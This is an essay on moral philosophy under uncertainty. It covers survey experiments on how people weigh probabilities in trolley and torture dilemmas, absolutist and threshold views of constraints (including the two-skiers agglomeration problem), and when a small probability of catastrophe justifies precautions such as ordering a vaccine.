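In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether people weigh probabilities as expected harm requires. In their first experiment, a man can save people from a terrorist attack only by a plan that kills or might kill bystanders. Each of 110 participants read one version. The plan was supported by 27% when it killed 99 people to save 100, 48% when it killed one to save two, and 80% when it killed one to save 100. When it carried a 2% risk of killing one person to save two, 82% supported it.

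Each version had fewer than about 30 readers, so the difference between 27% and 48% could be chance, although confidence ratings also differed, and more clearly. The other results suggest that people care about the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. A 2% risk of one death is 0.02 expected deaths, so saving two people at that risk has the same ratio, 100 to 1, as killing one to save 100. In follow-up experiments, people found killing 100 to save 200 about as acceptable as killing one to save two, though it saves 99 more lives on balance. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, think this is reasonable, since we can regard the larger exchange as a hundred of the smaller ones.

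Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that people's judgments fit threshold deontology, with thresholds far below the destruction of a city. The psychologist Paul Conway is more cautious, arguing in Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that dilemmas like these can reveal how people reach moral judgments but not whether those people are deontologists or utilitarians.

In the follow-ups, support for killing one to save two also depended on the story. It was 49% when Harry had an unspecified plan, and 80% when a man called Bob could destroy a stray missile heading for a house, in an explosion that would kill someone in a field below. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have made people more decisive. But the stories also differ morally, because Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, while the death in Bob's story is a side effect. There is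 therefore no single verdict on killing one to save two that could serve as an anchor, even when every outcome is stipulated.

### An uncertain killing and an uncertain catastrophe

Ryazanov and colleagues used the missile story to compare two kinds of uncertainty. In an experiment with 616 participants, the missile would certainly hit the house, but the explosion might not kill anyone. Whenever they lowered the probability of killing, they raised the number of people in the field to keep the expected deaths the same. To save five people in the house, for example, Bob might have to kill one person for certain or take a 1% risk of killing 100.

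In another experiment, with 603 people, the explosion would certainly kill, but the missile might miss. For example, Bob might have to kill one person to prevent five certain deaths, or to prevent a 1% chance of 500 deaths. The table shows the share of people who thought Bob should fire, averaged over three ratios of expected lives saved to expected lives lost.

| Probability | If this is the chance that the explosion kills | If this is the chance that the missile hits |
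|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 40% |
| 10% | 74% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% |
| 50% | 78% | 68% |
| 100% | 77% | 84% |

The cases in the bottom row are essentially the same in both experiments, so the seven-point gap there suggests how much two groups of online participants can differ by chance. The middle column shows no clear trend. In the right-hand column, support falls by more than half as the missile becomes less likely to hit, even though the number of people it threatens rises to compensate.

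People were willing to multiply harm by probability when the killing was uncertain, but resisted doing so when the catastrophe was uncertain. Shou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which most people who would kill one person to save five changed their minds once the five were less than certain to die.

Ordinary attitudes to risk do not explain this very well. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, which fits the right-hand column. But they also tend to prefer a gamble to a sure loss, so they should have much preferred a 1% risk of killing 100 people to killing one for certain, and there was no clear sign that they did.

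A better explanation may be that participants judged Bob by the most likely outcome of his choice. If he kills someone to stop a missile that has a 1% chance of hitting, 99 times out of 100 he has killed for nothing, whereas taking a 1% risk of killing people to stop a missile that will certainly hit saves everybody 99 times out of 100. Most participants were apparently not convinced by the expected-harm argument that the rare cases make up for this because they involve so many more people.

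These are averages, and individuals may disagree a great deal. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo studied choices between rescuing more people with a lower chance of success and rescuing fewer with a higher chance. People differed widely in how much risk they would take, even though neither option required killing anyone.

How much danger people are in to begin with also matters. For *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,019 people. In half of the experiment's stories, a plan for Harry to save two people would raise four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. That adds one expected death among the bystanders, whatever their initial risk. Participants rated the plan from −5 (very confident that Harry should not carry it out) to 5 (very confident that he should).

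| Bystanders' risk of death | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Rises from 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| Rises from 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| Rises from 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| Rises from 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

People may have been judging by the bystanders' final risk of death. Four certain deaths seem far too many to accept for saving two people if you forget that the four would probably have died anyway. But in later experiments the effect grew when people compared the increases in risk directly, so it is unlikely to be a simple oversight. Many people seem to think that taking away someone's last chance of survival is especially bad. The pattern did not appear when the plan reduced a group's risk of death, or when similar choices involved only money.

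If people give disproportionate weight to certain death, their judgments about certain killing can mislead us about risky acts. A person who firmly rejects a plan that makes four deaths certain may accept one that adds just as many expected deaths by endangering people who were safe.

### What people assume about torture

In the ticking bomb case, people are told to treat several things as certain. Spino and Cummins (2014), in *The Ticking Time Bomb*, varied these assumptions in online surveys of hundreds of people. According to Jarrett (2014), in *People's support for torture in "ticking time bomb scenarios"*, support for torture fell when people learned that it would probably not work or that interrogators could use other methods. It rose when the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb himself.

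People supported torture more when the captive had planted the bomb, but not because he was more likely to know where it was. Spino and Cummins infer that people endorsed torture partly as retribution. They may be right, but people who share McMahan's view that a guilty captive is liable to torture would respond the same way without any desire to punish him. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking about a bomber whose bomb the police have already found. Someone who wants retribution may still want him to suffer, but McMahan's justification would no longer apply, because torturing him would not spare anyone else.

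Neither explanation accounts for a result that the researcher Joe Young describes in Political Violence at Glance's *Questions on Torture with Joe Young*. Americans were more willing to support torturing a detainee from the Middle East than one from the United States, Britain or China. They may have assumed that the Middle Eastern detainee was more likely to be guilty, or cared less about what happened to him. A philosopher who tells the story of the bomb in Paris does not intend the fanatic's nationality to matter, but listeners may imagine one.

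Beliefs about whether torture works also matter outside these stories. Houck, McFarland and colleagues report in *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action* that people explaining their opinions of torture relied more on whether it works than on whether it is wrong in itself. Such people are likely to still draw on their own beliefs about whether torture works when asked to assume that it is certain to succeed.

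### Can a case be useful if people fail to imagine it?

Suppose that Anna and Ben both hear about the bomb in Paris. Anna says that the authorities may torture the man, though she privately thinks torture has only a 60% chance of working. Ben says that they may not, because he thinks the chance is 5%. Ben's answer doesn't make him an absolutist, since he might change his mind if he believed that torture would work, as the story says. Anna's answer is a judgment about a 60% chance rather than a certainty. If we now tell her that torture is only 80% likely to work and she still approves, we might conclude that she is willing to lower her standards, when 80% is higher than the chance she had assumed.

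A defender of thought experiments can reply that the problem is with Anna and Ben, not the case. There may be a correct answer to what the authorities should do if torture is certain to work, even if hardly anyone manages to consider that question. Klampfer points out that ordinary moral reasoning is full of idealised questions, such as "What if everyone did that?" We keep the Golden Rule even though people are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's place. We also don't have to treat a verdict about a case as proof. Nelkin and colleagues explain that philosophers weigh such verdicts against general principles and may reject some of the verdicts.

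This reply is correct but incomplete. The experiments cannot show that stipulating certainty is illegitimate, or that a principle is false because people misunderstood the case meant to support it. But philosophers usually judge a case by consulting their intuitions, and an intuition about an outcome with a 60% chance is poor evidence about a certain one. Shou and colleagues suppose that trained philosophers are better than most people at setting their beliefs aside. That seems plausible, but their experiments did not test it. A philosopher who finds the footbridge verdict obvious may never have asked herself whether she believes the trolley would stop.

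All of this evidence comes from people imagining what someone should do, usually at a computer and for little or no money. They might judge differently if they had to act. Researchers cannot arrange real killings, and *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of experiments that simulate them, notes a critic's worry that even simulated cruelty can traumatise participants. So it is hard to say how closely the percentages would match those in a real emergency. The finding that people doubt what a story tells them is better supported, because different laboratories have found it using many different stories.

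Shou and colleagues recommend that researchers state outcomes numerically and ask participants how likely they think each one is. Similarly, a philosopher can ask a friend who has just judged the Paris bomb case what she pictured happening after the torture began. If she pictured the man lying for several hours, her verdict was about a different case from the one she was given.

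## How sure must one be before risking a forbidden act?

Like the judge in the murder trial, an absolutist has to decide how likely a violation must be before a moral constraint forbids the act. Huemer considers three answers and finds serious problems with all of them.

Almost everything we do has some chance of breaking almost any moral rule, so if any chance were too much, almost everything would be wrong. Huemer's example is the rule that one must always keep one's promises. Whatever you do this afternoon might break a promise you made years ago and have forgotten, so by that standard it would be wrong.

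She could say instead that the constraint forbids an act only if the act is certain to violate it. But then the constraint would forbid almost nothing. Even an executioner who was 99.9% sure that his prisoner was innocent could kill him if enough good would come of it.

That leaves a risk threshold somewhere in between. Suppose she sets it at 10%. A good enough result can then justify an act that is less than 10% likely to kill an innocent person, but nothing can justify a riskier one. This is much more sensible. However, she will struggle to explain why the limit is 10% rather than 9% or 11%, and the threshold has strange results when someone takes more than one risk.

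Some absolutists hope to avoid the choice by appealing to intentions. On their view, intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong, but harming them as a side effect is sometimes permissible. A bomber pilot may not know whether there are civilians near his target, but he can know that he is not trying to kill any. Huemer replies that we sometimes intend to harm a person who may or may not be innocent. The executioner intends to kill the man in front of him, but he still needs to know how much doubt about the man's guilt is too much.

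### Two skiers

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith tested the threshold view with a case that has dominated the discussion since. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman believes she ought to kill a skier who is trying to kill people but must never kill one who is endangering them by accident. She cannot tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

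Suppose her risk threshold is 10% and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. She may shoot either one, because 8% is below the threshold. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, so if she shoots both, she has about a 15% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is above the threshold. (In general, if each skier has a probability *p* of being innocent, this chance is 2*p* − *p*².) So it seems that she may shoot each skier but not both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

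She might answer that she makes two decisions, neither of which carries more than an 8% risk. Now suppose she could kill both skiers with one bullet. Firing it would be a single act with a 15% risk, so she would have to use two bullets instead. It is very hard to believe that she should care how many bullets she uses, since either way the same skiers would die, the same twenty people would live, and her evidence would be the same.

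Many absolutists would let her shoot even an innocent skier because he threatens other people, so Huemer prefers an example about criminal courts. In it, a court convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is 1 in 10,000. That standard is far stricter than any real court's, but after 1,054 convictions the chance that the court has punished an innocent person is more than 10%. With a stricter standard of proof, it would take more convictions to reach the same chance.

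Huemer thinks a threshold conflicts with a plausible principle. If you may do each of two things whether or not you do the other, then you may do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like that of a bomb disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will blow herself up if she cuts both. The skiers are different, because shooting one does not make the other any more likely to be innocent.

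A defender of thresholds could reply that the first shot uses up most of the marksman's allowance of risk. Huemer objects that juries would then need allowances too. If the limit were 5%, a jury that had convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would have to be about 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury could convict the same defendant at 95% certainty. If all juries shared one allowance, each conviction would raise the certainty required for the next, until juries could convict nobody without virtual certainty.

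The philosopher Patrick Hawley suggested that people should first rule out every combination of acts that is too risky and then choose the best of what remains. The marksman would have to shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people. In his doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) shows that this rule sometimes leaves no options. A doctor must give each of thirty patients either drug A or drug B. For each patient, A has a 90% chance of being the cure and a 10% chance of being harmful, and for B the chances are reversed. Even if the rule forbids only a more than 95% chance of harming somebody, the doctor may not give everyone A, because that has about a 96% chance of harming at least one patient. Every other combination is more dangerous, so the rule forbids them all, even though she should obviously give everyone A.

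### A limit for each person

In 2008, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. Each skier, if innocent, has a right not to be killed by the marksman, and there is no third person whose right is also at stake. Since neither skier has more than an 8% chance of being innocent, she may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. The proposal also explains why we can accept criminal courts, which are bound to punish some innocent people but pose only a small risk to any particular innocent person.

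The agglomeration problem arises again when the same person faces several risks. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a drug that might harm her. If each drug has an 8% chance of harming her, the doctor is permitted to give her any one of them, but if she takes all three, the chance that at least one will harm her is about 22%.

Huemer raises a more damaging objection. He imagines a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which will save many times more lives than it takes. The soldier may shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian. He may bomb a building with 500 people in it, knowing there is a 10% chance that they are all civilians and that otherwise they are all combatants. Or he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile,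 killing a million civilians.

| Tactic | Highest risk of wrongful death for any one person | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy a city. If those were his only choices, he would have to destroy the city. A different limit would not avoid this result, because Huemer could change the numbers to match.

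*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum, 2017) gives a less violent example. If you drive to the shops for running shoes, you will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person, who could be anyone on Earth. The risk to each person is about 1 in 7 billion, but you obviously must not go. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could agree, since consequences still count below their threshold and a pair of shoes is not worth a life. But if the drive would also save two people, the consequences favour going, and nobody's risk is anywhere near the threshold. An absolutist who lets you go therefore allows you to kill one person to save two, provided that you don't know whom you will kill.

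### Where could a threshold come from?

Applying the threshold to each person also leaves its level unexplained. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tickets are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates. The heads ticket will do better if the coin lands heads, but nobody has a good reason to choose it before the toss.

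Tarsney applies this to a man who has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help his friend Petunia paint her house. If he made no promise, going to the game would be better. But he is an absolutist about promises, so Tarsney treats breaking one as worse than any other result and keeping one as better than any other. The table shows how likely each choice is to turn out at least as well as each result in the left column.

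| Result | Painting, if a promise is 50% likely | Game, if a promise is 50% likely | Painting, if a promise is 49% likely | Game, if a promise is 49% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without having promised | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Seeing the game without having promised | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

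If the promise is 50% likely, painting is at least as good as the game in every row and better in two, so he must paint. If the promise is 49% likely, the game is slightly better in the third row, so painting no longer dominates and, under this principle, he may see the game. The 50% threshold follows from the principle rather than being chosen separately.

A 50% threshold is much too high for killing. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not stop worrying about punishing the innocent because the defendant's chance of innocence is 49% rather than 51%. He answers that stochastic dominance sets only a minimum, and that other principles may require more caution. But those principles would then have to set the threshold for killing, which leaves open where that threshold comes from. Tarsney also admits that if the threshold depends on how serious the violation is, it is hard to resist simply weighting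 seriousness by probability.

A less obvious problem is that the argument works only if keeping a promise is supremely good, as well as breaking one being supremely bad. If helping Petunia were worth the same whether or not he had promised, the game would always have some chance of being better than anything painting could offer, so painting would dominate only if the promise were certain. Perhaps an absolutist can think of keeping a promise as supremely good, but it is strange to think of not killing that way. A person who doesn't shoot a stranger has not done something better than saving a thousand lives. Tarsney notes that either assumption is enough by itself if the agent is also unsure enough about the value of her options in other respects, and the threshold can then be close to zero. So an absolutist can get a stricter threshold, but it will depend on how uncertain she is about everything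 else.

Tarsney responds to the skiers case by arguing that constraints apply to one choice at a time. The marksman has two choices, whether to kill one skier and whether to kill the other, even if she carries out both with one bullet. He compares her to someone with a button that will both tell a friend a white lie about his haircut and steal $1,000 from a large company for charity. If other buttons would do either thing alone, she makes two moral choices when she presses the one that does both.

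This seems right, but it does not help if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither. She then has a single choice with a 15% risk, and with a threshold of 10% she must let twenty people die. If she had also been able to shoot the skiers separately, she would have been permitted to kill them both. Tarsney concedes that this is very counterintuitive, but he argues that any absolutist who accepts some risk must accept something just as strange.

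His argument is a chain of cases. Suppose someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people. Then a thousand people may each do so on separate occasions, although some innocent person will almost certainly die. If they may, it is hard to see why one woman may not take all thousand risks during her life, or take them all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or press a master button that does the same thing. In the next case there are no separate buttons, so she must take all of the risks or none. The risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die. Finally, she is told their names, so she is killing ten people she can name to save 10,000.

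Tarsney thinks an absolutist should object when the separate buttons disappear. This is the least bad place to object, but still a bad one, because buttons that nobody was going to press make no difference to who lives or dies. A threshold deontologist who already thinks it permissible to kill ten people to save 10,000 doesn't need to object at any point.

### Strict priority and bounded value

An absolutist can also drop the fixed threshold and compare her options with one another. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that two rules that do this avoid the inconsistencies that fixed thresholds produce.

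One is strict priority, which means choosing the act with the least expected wrongdoing and considering how much good each act could do only to break ties. This gives the right answer about the thirty patients, since giving everyone drug A is the least dangerous choice. But suppose an ambulance driver can take a slow road with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, or a fast road with a 2 in 1,000,000 chance. Her patient will live only if she takes the fast road. If the rule against killing has strict priority over saving lives, she must take the slow one.

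The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strict priority implausibly fanatical for this reason, and reports that Lee-Stronach avoids the problem by also ignoring small probabilities. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) argues that strict priorities can then give satisfactory guidance. If the driver ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000, both roads count as safe and she can save her patient.

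As with the skiers, small risks that are ignored one at a time can add up. If the ambulance service makes a million such journeys by fast roads, it should expect to kill two pedestrians. Each driver ignores her own small risk, but the manager who plans the service can hardly ignore two deaths, so someone has to decide whether the cutoff applies to each journey or to the whole service. Ignoring small probabilities also does nothing to soften strict priority when the risks are larger. If each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, the marksman may not shoot either of them, even if an avalanche is about to bury a city.

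The other rule limits how much good consequences can count. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) begins with the claim that we should save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches, and defends such claims using ordinary expected utility theory. Each further headache prevented counts for less, so that their total value never reaches the value of a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example for constraints, in which saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person is a loss of 1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, because the loss is greater than any possible gain. A 10% risk of killing one is an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so any lower risk is permissible if the act saves enough people.

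The 10% threshold is now less arbitrary because it comes from comparing two values. A less serious violation, with a disvalue of only 200, would have a threshold of 50%. But the risk someone may take also depends on how many people she would save. Suppose that saving *n* lives is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Lives saved | Value | Highest justifiable risk of killing one innocent person |
|---|---|---|
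| 1 | 50 | 5% |
| 10 | 90.9 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 95.2 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 99.0 | 9.9% |
| 1,000,000 | just under 100 | just under 10% |

The marksman may shoot one skier, because saving ten people adds 90.9 and an 8% risk subtracts 80. Once she has saved them, saving the other ten adds only 4.3, so she may not take another 8% risk. She also may not shoot both skiers with one bullet, because that would add 95.2 and subtract 160. She is therefore forbidden to shoot both whether she uses one bullet or two, but only because saving the second ten is worth almost nothing once she has saved the first.

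Lee-Stronach himself asks why helping one person should matter less because others have been helped. If the marksman avoids this discount by judging each shot separately, each is worth 90.9 again, and she is permitted to shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one. He says in his thesis that the approach he developed with Lazar works only if there is a principled way to decide whether to judge single acts or whole sequences.

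An upper limit on the value of saving lives is especially awkward in arguments about catastrophe, because above some point even enormous differences in the number of deaths hardly count. On the illustrative scale, saving 100 people for certain is worth slightly more than a 99% chance of saving a billion. Another scale would give different numbers, but any scale with an upper limit has the same problem.

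In defence, Lee-Stronach argues that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. If a government makes its people happy by torturing a child, their happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture. This attractive idea suggests that lives count for less only when someone saves them by doing wrong. A rescuer choosing between saving 100 people and probably saving a billion could then count everyone in full.

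But if the skier is guilty, the marksman does nothing wrong by shooting him, so the lives she saves should count in full. Given enough people in the avalanche's path, even a 1% chance that he is guilty would outweigh a 99% chance that he is innocent. The constraint would then forbid shooting only when she was certain of his innocence, and Huemer rejected that option because it forbids almost nothing. To avoid this result, Lee-Stronach would have to say that the risk of doing wrong reduces the value of the good she does, even if she turns out to have done nothing wrong.

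Huemer thinks giving up absolutism is simpler. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with some finite weight *W*, then a violation with probability *p* can count with weight *p* × *W*. Suppose that killing an innocent person weighs as much as letting 1,000 people die. An 8% risk of killing an innocent person then weighs as much as letting 80 people die. The marksman may not shoot either skier to save ten people, but if each avalanche would kill 100, she may shoot both, however many bullets she uses.

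Someone who accepts this view still has to choose *W* and accept that it is permissible to kill an innocent person to save more than 1,000 others. Tarsney thinks the view abandons most of what was distinctive about believing in constraints. That is true for absolutists, but threshold deontologists already accept that enough lives can outweigh a constraint. For them, *p* × *W* is a natural bridge principle, and it avoids the problems with skiers and juries.

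### Is a risk of killing just a fraction of a killing?

Multiplying by *p* assumes that an 8% risk of a wrong is 8% as bad as the wrong. Tenenbaum thinks people who believe in constraints have no reason to accept this. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, a 10% chance of telling someone a falsehood is not obviously a tenth as disrespectful. He suggests that killing someone, endangering someone's life and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, with different rules. We must not kill, we may endanger someone's life only for a very significant good, and we may impose trivial risks for small benefits. On this view, you may drive at high speed to catch a murderer, but not to get an apology from a driver who cut you off.

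Sven Ove Hansson is also sceptical of applying expected utility theory here. The theory gives each outcome a value that does not depend on how likely it was or what else might have happened. In his earlier example, someone throws a brick from a high building without looking. If the brick lands on empty ground, the theory gives the outcome the same value as if the thrower had first made sure nobody was there. But many people would say that he wronged the people who might have been below, even though the brick hit nobody. We could describe the outcome as "throwing a brick recklessly and missing" and give it a lower value, but that value would then depend on the probabilities, which the theory was supposed to keep separate.

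This is a good objection to treating the marksman's shot as a mixture of 8% murder and 92% rescue. Even if the skier turns out to be guilty, the marksman has still shot a man who, for all she knew, was innocent. But it does not follow that probabilities are unimportant. Someone who throws a brick into a crowded street wrongs people more seriously than someone who throws one into a field where hikers occasionally walk.

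Tenenbaum tries to distinguish endangering people from being likely to hurt them. He imagines being such a bad driver and such a bad shot that giving a man a lift would be more likely to kill him than firing a few shots at him from ten metres away. He thinks that firing at the man would still endanger him and giving him a lift would not, even if the purpose in both cases was to make a baby laugh. But readers may have trouble believing these odds, just as people have trouble believing that a heavy man will stop a trolley. If Tenenbaum's driving really were more likely to kill someone than his shooting, he should not take passengers just to make a baby laugh.

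His approach may give the marksman a clear answer. He considers a rule that permits her to kill only people she *knows* to be culpable aggressors. With an 8% doubt about each skier, she presumably doesn't know this about either of them, so she may not shoot, however many bullets she has. But the confidence that knowledge requires may rise with the harm a mistake would do. Tenenbaum describes a man who lets children pet his llama and knows that it doesn't spit. When he learns that llama saliva would leave one girl in lifelong agony, he should no longer let her near it, although he has learned nothing new about whether it spits. Tenenbaum explains this by saying that the man may no longer count as knowing that it won't spit. A standard that rises with the possible harm sounds a good deal like weighing harm by probability, although Tenenbaum insists that the man's act changes in kind and does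 not just become gradually worse.

Tenenbaum also rejects Huemer's principle about combining permissible acts. He imagines taking his dog to work in a building where one colleague has a dangerous allergy to dogs. The colleague would be in danger only if the lift broke down with her and the dog inside, so an occasional ride is acceptable. If Tenenbaum becomes the lift operator and rides with the dog all day, the danger becomes serious. He thinks each ride is still permissible, but riding with the dog every day is not. Similarly, a person can reasonably cycle to one concert through heavy traffic but decide that cycling the same route to work for ten years is too dangerous.

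People do think like this, but Huemer's principle could still be right. Ten years of cycling also brings ten years of convenience, so if the first trip was worth the risk, the others should be too. Perhaps the cyclist was treating a very small risk as no risk at all, and noticed her mistake only when the trips added up. Tenenbaum admits that we must sometimes treat a series of acts just like one act with the same total risk. Firing six guns at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing one gun that is equally likely to kill her. It is hard to say which series must be treated this way and which should be judged differently.

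According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson proposes that it is acceptable to expose a person to a risk only if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. Driving is a plausible example, because drivers put one another at risk of death but can all get to work. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson never explains what makes a risk part of such a system. This objection matters most in emergencies, because people have seldom made rules for them.

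Even so, we can ask what rule the skiers would want. If the mountain police shot anyone who was 92% likely to be starting an avalanche on purpose, they would save 125 people for every innocent skier they killed. Someone as likely to be in an avalanche's path as to start one by accident would be much safer with the police on the mountain. A clumsy beginner who keeps straying onto the wrong slope might not be safer, and he could fairly complain that other people's safety depended on shooting people like him. He would have much less reason to complain if the police closed the slope after heavy snow instead.

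## When is it unreasonable to demand certainty before acting against a danger?

Mountain police who close a slope after heavy snow don't need to know that there will be an avalanche, or even think one likely. Closing the slope spoils a few people's afternoon, while an avalanche may kill them, so even a small probability of an avalanche is enough to justify the closure.

Suppose a new strain of flu is spreading among chickens and may start to spread among people. A pandemic would cost the country $1,000 billion, counting lives as well as money. The government can order a vaccine now for $1 billion, and the vaccine would prevent half of the loss. If the probability of a pandemic is *p*, the vaccine prevents an expected loss of *p* × $500 billion, so it is worth buying if *p* is more than 1 in 500, or 0.2%. In general, a precaution that costs *C* and removes a share *e* of a loss *L* is worth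 taking when

*p* > *C*/(*e* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is even lower for the landlord with the suspect boiler. If a $100 inspection would be sure to prevent a death, and he values his tenant's life at $10 million, he should pay for the inspection whenever the chance of a fatal leak is above 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the health minister will not order the vaccine until she is 95% sure that a pandemic is coming, even though the vaccine costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $500 billion in a pandemic. Her standard would make sense if the avoidable loss were about $1.05 billion, since 1 divided by 1.05 is about 0.95. With a loss of $500 billion, she would refuse to spend $1 billion to prevent an expected loss of $450 billion even when she was 90% sure.

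The minister can be as careful as she likes about the facts and still buy the vaccine, so refusing to buy it isn't just being careful about the facts, though she may think it is. Buying the vaccine doesn't commit her to believing that there will be a pandemic, just as buying fire insurance doesn't commit her to believing that her house will burn down.

Her figure of 95% may come from a misunderstanding of statistics. Scientists conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. That does not mean they can be 95% sure the result is real. The convention also has its own purpose, to keep false findings out of journals, where other researchers would build on them. A study of whether the strain spreads between people might fail to reach significance only because it had few patients. If the minister still thought there was a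 30% chance of a pandemic, that would be 150 times her threshold for acting.

The minister might object that a government that always acts at 0.2% will waste its money 499 times out of 500. That is true, and people might stop turning up for their injections after repeated false alarms. The cost of false alarms belongs in *C*, but *C* would have to be $475 billion before 95% became the right threshold. The minister has an estimate of the probability and thinks it is too low to act on, so she isn't making the separate objection that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster.

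### The cost of waiting

A better reply is that she only wants more evidence, not certainty. If she waits and the danger passes, she will save the whole $1 billion.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a pandemic, which would cause $1,000 billion in losses without a vaccine and $500 billion with one. If the minister orders the vaccine now for $1 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion + 0.05 × $500 billion, or $26 billion. If she waits and learns in time whether a pandemic is coming, she will buy the vaccine only if one is, and the expected cost is 0.05 × $501 billion, or $25.05 billion. If she waits and learns too late, the expected cost is 0.05 × $1,000 billion, or $50 billion.

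Waiting therefore saves $0.95 billion in expectation if a warning would come in time, and loses $24 billion if it would not. It is the better choice only if the minister can be at least about 96% sure (24 ÷ 24.95) of getting that warning in time. She no longer has to be nearly certain of the pandemic itself before she acts.

| Chance of a pandemic | Order now ($bn) | Wait, with timely warning ($bn) | Wait, without it ($bn) | How likely timely warning must be for waiting to win |
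|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 1% | 6 | 5.0 | 10 | 80% |
| 5% | 26 | 25.05 | 50 | 96% |
| 20% | 101 | 100.2 | 200 | 99% |

Waiting is easiest to defend when the danger is just above the action threshold, and an expensive precaution also strengthens the case for waiting. If the vaccine cost $20 billion, ordering it against a 5% danger would still be worthwhile, but waiting would be better if the chance of a timely warning were above about 21%.

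These figures are based on the assumption that the vaccine would work just as well if she ordered it later, which favors waiting. If a late order would prevent 45% of the loss instead of 50%, waiting would cost $27.55 billion even with a guaranteed warning, and ordering now would be better.

Some dangers are more likely than others to give a timely warning. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. They say that the earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But nine safe flights were weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, there would still be a 63% chance of nine safe ones in a row. The flight record could not have proved that the shuttle was dangerous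 until a crew had died.

The minister is in a better position because laboratories can test whether the strain is adapting to human beings, and hospitals can look for early cases. She should pay for this work whatever else she decides, because ordering a vaccine doesn't stop her from investigating. If the manufacturer will let her cancel the order for a small fee, she has hardly any reason to wait before placing it.

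### When to insist on proof

Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a cathedral's tower will collapse within the year. They should close the square beneath it this afternoon, but they should not pull the tower down before surveying it. Nobody can put a medieval tower back, and the survey would take only a week, which adds little risk once the square is closed. The engineers can reasonably say that the same evidence is strong enough to justify closing the square but not demolishing the tower.

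A high standard of proof is right when acting requires a large sacrifice or cannot be undone, or when people can soon learn much more with little effort. But irreversibility does not always favour waiting. If the engineers had no way to keep people out of the square, waiting could lead to deaths, which are also irreversible.

Criminal courts have a further reason to insist on proof. The vaccine costs $1 billion whether or not there is a pandemic, but the worst harm from convicting someone arises only if he is innocent. Let *D* be the badness of convicting an innocent person, *B* the badness of acquitting a guilty one, and *p* the probability of guilt. Convicting is better when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, that is, when *p* is above *D*/(*B* + *D*). The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person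 to suffer. On the simplest reading, *D* is ten times *B*, and the court should convict when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If *D* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 99%.

Someone who accepts a moral constraint against punishing the innocent has another reason to require a high probability of guilt before punishing a man. But she can still let the police arrest him on reasonable suspicion, since they can release him the next morning if they were wrong.

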